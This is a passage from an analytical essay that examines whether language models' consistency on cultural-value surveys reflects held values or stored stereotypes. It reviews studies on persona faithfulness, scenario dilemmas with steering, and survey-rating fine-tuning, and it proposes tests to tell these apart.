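Consistency can also hide the fact that a model never had the intended values. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, separate this problem from later changes in values. They built 1,238 simulated people from WVS respondents and gave each a demographic profile, a randomly chosen style of discussion, and a high, middle or low position on each axis of the cultural map. In 3,895 conversations, pairs from different cultural backgrounds debated topics such as water limits for farmers, tuition fees and the retirement age. After each conversation, the model stored a summary for use in the next one.

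Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each simulated person expressed. Faithfulness means the first two conversations fit the assigned values, and drift means the whole history gives a different result from those two conversations. The table uses the stricter of two standards, so a balanced position does not count as support for an assigned leaning. The researchers removed the demographic details for the 82 people in the "values only" condition.

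| Model | Faithful at the start, full profile | Faithful at the start, values only | Drift, full profile | Drift, values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% | 8.5% |

More than half of the simulated people expressed the wrong values from the start, and very few changed later. A test that measured only drift would have rated these simulations highly durable.

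The method partly explains the low drift figures. Atif and colleagues compare each person's first two conversations with that person's whole history of about six, so the first two make up around a third of what they are compared with. The stored summaries also gave the models their earlier positions. Comparing the first two conversations with the last two would be a better test.

The high failure rate at the start is also uncertain. In a sample of 40 conversations, agreement between the judge and human annotators was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People assigned to the middle of an axis were especially likely to count as unfaithful, and it is unclear how someone with no leaning could meet a standard that requires one. Many who began as moderates ended up in the traditional and survival-oriented category. The topics may have encouraged this, because a debate about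 unemployment benefits naturally turns to economic security.

The effect of removing demographic details is the most direct evidence on stereotyping. The full profiles gave GPT-4o information about a person's values as well as labels such as country, religion and occupation. If the labels pulled its answers away from the stated values, it was stereotyping. Its score was 27 percentage points higher without the labels, which suggests that they did. But Atif and colleagues chose the 82 people in that test to cover all combinations of values, so the group may have included fewer moderates, which would raise the score whether or not the labels mattered. Testing GPT-4o on the full profiles of the same 82 people would show whether removing the labels caused the improvement.

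An instruction to argue persuasively also raised the odds of unfaithfulness, about fivefold for GPT-4o and threefold for the other two models. A model told to persuade may use whatever points seem strongest, even if the person it is playing would reject them.

### From survey answers to practical choices

The second premise of the argument is weakest when the task changes. If a user asks whether to have her elderly parents move in, the program has no number to look up, but a richer stereotype could produce an answer. A model that associates Nigeria with religion and respect for elders could infer that a Nigerian daughter should take her parents in, much as a novelist can work out what a character would do without sharing their values.

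In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the ten indicators behind the cultural map into 600 dilemmas about family, work and law. One is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two options and converted the results into a position on the map. They then measured that position's distance from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

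The researchers first told three small models only that they were a person born and living in the country. This brought the models significantly closer to the country in only one of 12 cases, Gemma for Denmark. They then gave the models a profile based on the country's average WVS answers. The India profile described a man called Aarav, who considers God very important and homosexuality rarely justifiable. Finally, they combined the profile with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. The table shows distances from India on their version of the map, which uses a different scale from Daryani and colleagues' version.

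| Model | No country named | Country named | National profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |

The profile is a national template written as a description of one man. Qwen and Gemma used it to make choices about situations it didn't mention, and moved more than a point closer to India. Their values had not changed in any lasting way, since the profile was only in the prompt. This is good evidence that a template can carry over to new situations, so success on practical dilemmas is not enough to distinguish a value from a stereotype.

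The steering results are less informative than they look, because the researchers chose each country's steering strength to minimize the distance to that country's survey position. They did this on separate dilemmas, but the small distances still partly reflect the adjustment.

Steering did show that the models don't store answers as separate entries in a table. Moving a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other, by 72% to 81% as much on average, whereas changing one entry in the program's table would leave the others as they were. The two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.47, but a stereotype of a "traditional society" would link them too.

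People's survey answers also only partly predict their practical choices. Dang and colleagues gave 65 Vietnamese people the ten survey questions and 30 of the dilemmas. Answers to six of the ten questions were significantly related to the matching choices on at least one of two tests, but for one of the six, trust, the correlation was negative. Since people's survey answers don't predict all their choices, we shouldn't expect a model's to.

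#### Does survey training change behavior?

Dang and colleagues tested prompting and steering. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead trained three open models on survey ratings and checked whether the models' judgments changed. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten Schwartz values and had each model rate them from 1 to 6. They then trained a separate version for each value, changing the ratings of that value's statements to the lowest score and leaving the other ratings as they were. They also trained a control version on the original ratings.

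On statements left out of training, ratings of the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers then turned to a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone has refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that cares less about security should be less inclined to side with the person who refused. The score adds up the changes in the probability of each verdict:

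gain = change for the expected verdict − change for the opposite verdict + ½ × change for "neutral"

If training moves ten percentage points of probability from the opposite verdict to the expected one, the gain is 20.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
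| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Weighted average | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Training the models on ratings changed their judgments about disputes they had not seen, which stored answers alone could not explain. The exception was conformity, which the models learned to rate low without changing their verdicts to match.

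Nie and colleagues traced this to the wording of the statements. About three-quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow" or "obey", and when GPT-4o rewrote them in terms of taking action, the gains became positive in all three models. Rewriting the universalism statements in the opposite direction turned Qwen's gain of 14.6 into a loss of 11.8. If the training had changed the models' values, the phrasing shouldn't have mattered this much. The rewriting may also have changed which value the statements expressed, although Nie and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to preserve it.

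Nie and colleagues also had the models play text-based games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI. Models trained to rate achievement low scored 3 to 10 points lower than the control version, while training models to rate power low had mixed effects. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing a change in what a model pursues. However, the researchers lowered one value at a time and did not use any country's averages, so it is unclear whether training on Nigerian answers would change a model's advice in the same way.

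*RobotValues* (2026) examines the opposite direction, from choices to survey answers. The researchers trained a small model on conflicts between values in household robot tasks, telling it each time which value to put first. Afterward, naming a value also shifted the model's survey ratings more in the direction seen in people (the score rose from 0.215 to 0.281). The model became better at following instructions about values, which it could do without holding any of them.

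If a model has had no special training, its survey answers only weakly predict its judgments. Shen and colleagues asked models to rate actions in everyday situations, including whether someone should take in elderly in-laws or find them a nearby care home. In most cases, the correlation between these ratings and the models' answers to the matching WVS questions was 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the situations, and some of the actions may fit the survey questions poorly.

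### Is a stable disposition already a value?

Some philosophers would object to the argument because they think there is nothing further to find behind a model's behavior. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the dispositionalist view that to believe or desire something is to have suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Narrow versions include only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, while wide versions also include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, holds a wide version in which a person believes something to the extent that she fits the pattern of acting, thinking and feeling that we associate with that belief. Someone who fits it only in part is an in-between case.

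If valuing works the same way, a model whose answers, advice and choices all fit Nigerian values would, on the narrow view, have those values. It would not matter whether they began as a stereotype, just as it doesn't matter whether a person picked up her values by imitating others. On the wide view, the model would also need to have the right experiences, and no survey or dilemma can establish that it does.

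This is a serious objection to the idea that a stereotype could pass every possible test and still be only a stereotype, but it does little to defend the durability tests that researchers actually use. Giving the same answer to a reworded question is one disposition among many, and people can have it without holding the value. An anthropologist might describe Nigerian views on abortion the same way for forty years while disagreeing with them, and her own views would show in how she votes and what she tells her daughter.

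*Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, similarly connects belief to behavior. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" is a stretch for a passive system that only returns probabilities for the next token, but increasingly appropriate as developers build models into larger systems that do more. By the same reasoning, a model's choices as an agent are better evidence of its values than a survey answer between 1 and 10.

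Another reply is that the argument confuses whether a model's values have changed durably with whether they are the right ones for a country's people. A model could sincerely and permanently adopt the average Nigerian view, which would be a durable change toward a poor target. Conversely, the minority-view model's values may be durable even though it scores badly. This reply is correct, and it is a reason to report consistency and accuracy separately. But it doesn't help a researcher infer a change in values from high scores on both, because the program also scores highly on both.

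Finally, developers may not need a model to hold a country's values. When the student in Lagos wonders how her parents will react to her leaving the church, she needs a good forecast, whatever the model's own opinion of religion. Wedgwood and colleagues found that predictions beat role-play in all 13 language-country pairs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but in only seven for Claude, so forecasting well may also be easier than imitating well.

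However, a forecaster should change its estimates when it learns more about a person or when a new survey appears, so it should not have the kind of consistency that durability tests reward. A forecast of how the student's parents will react also doesn't settle whether she should tell them.

### Tests that could tell them apart

The most useful tests are those where a stored template, a good forecaster and a model with its own values would behave differently. In the table, the template is tied to a country's name, and the model with its own values can also make forecasts when asked.

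| Test | Stored template | Good forecaster | Model with its own values | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name no country, and ask for the model's own view or advice | Has no country to look up, so the national answer disappears | Gives its usual answer, which need not resemble its forecasts | Gives the same view in surveys and in advice | Run for survey answers by Luther and Brown, Wedgwood and colleagues and others |
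| Give evidence about an atypical individual, such as the student in Lagos | Repeats the national answer | Moves its estimate toward her actual views | Estimates her views correctly, and keeps its own if asked for them | Run in part: Jiang and colleagues supplied people's own statements, and Atif and colleagues removed demographic details |
| Present a new situation that requires a choice | Fails if it is only a list of answers, but a rich stereotype may pass | Predicts what people in the country would choose | Chooses in line with its stated values without a reminder | Run by Dang and colleagues with prompts and steering, and by Nie and colleagues after survey training |
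| Supply a revised survey in which the country's average has moved | Repeats the old average | Updates its forecast | Updates its forecast, but changes its own view only if it finds a reason to | Proposal |
| Make the value costly, for example by taking away points in a game for acting on it | Gives the same answer whatever the cost | Predicts how much people would give up | Gives up some points to act on the value, and does so less often as the cost rises | Proposal; the games used by Nie and colleagues come closest |
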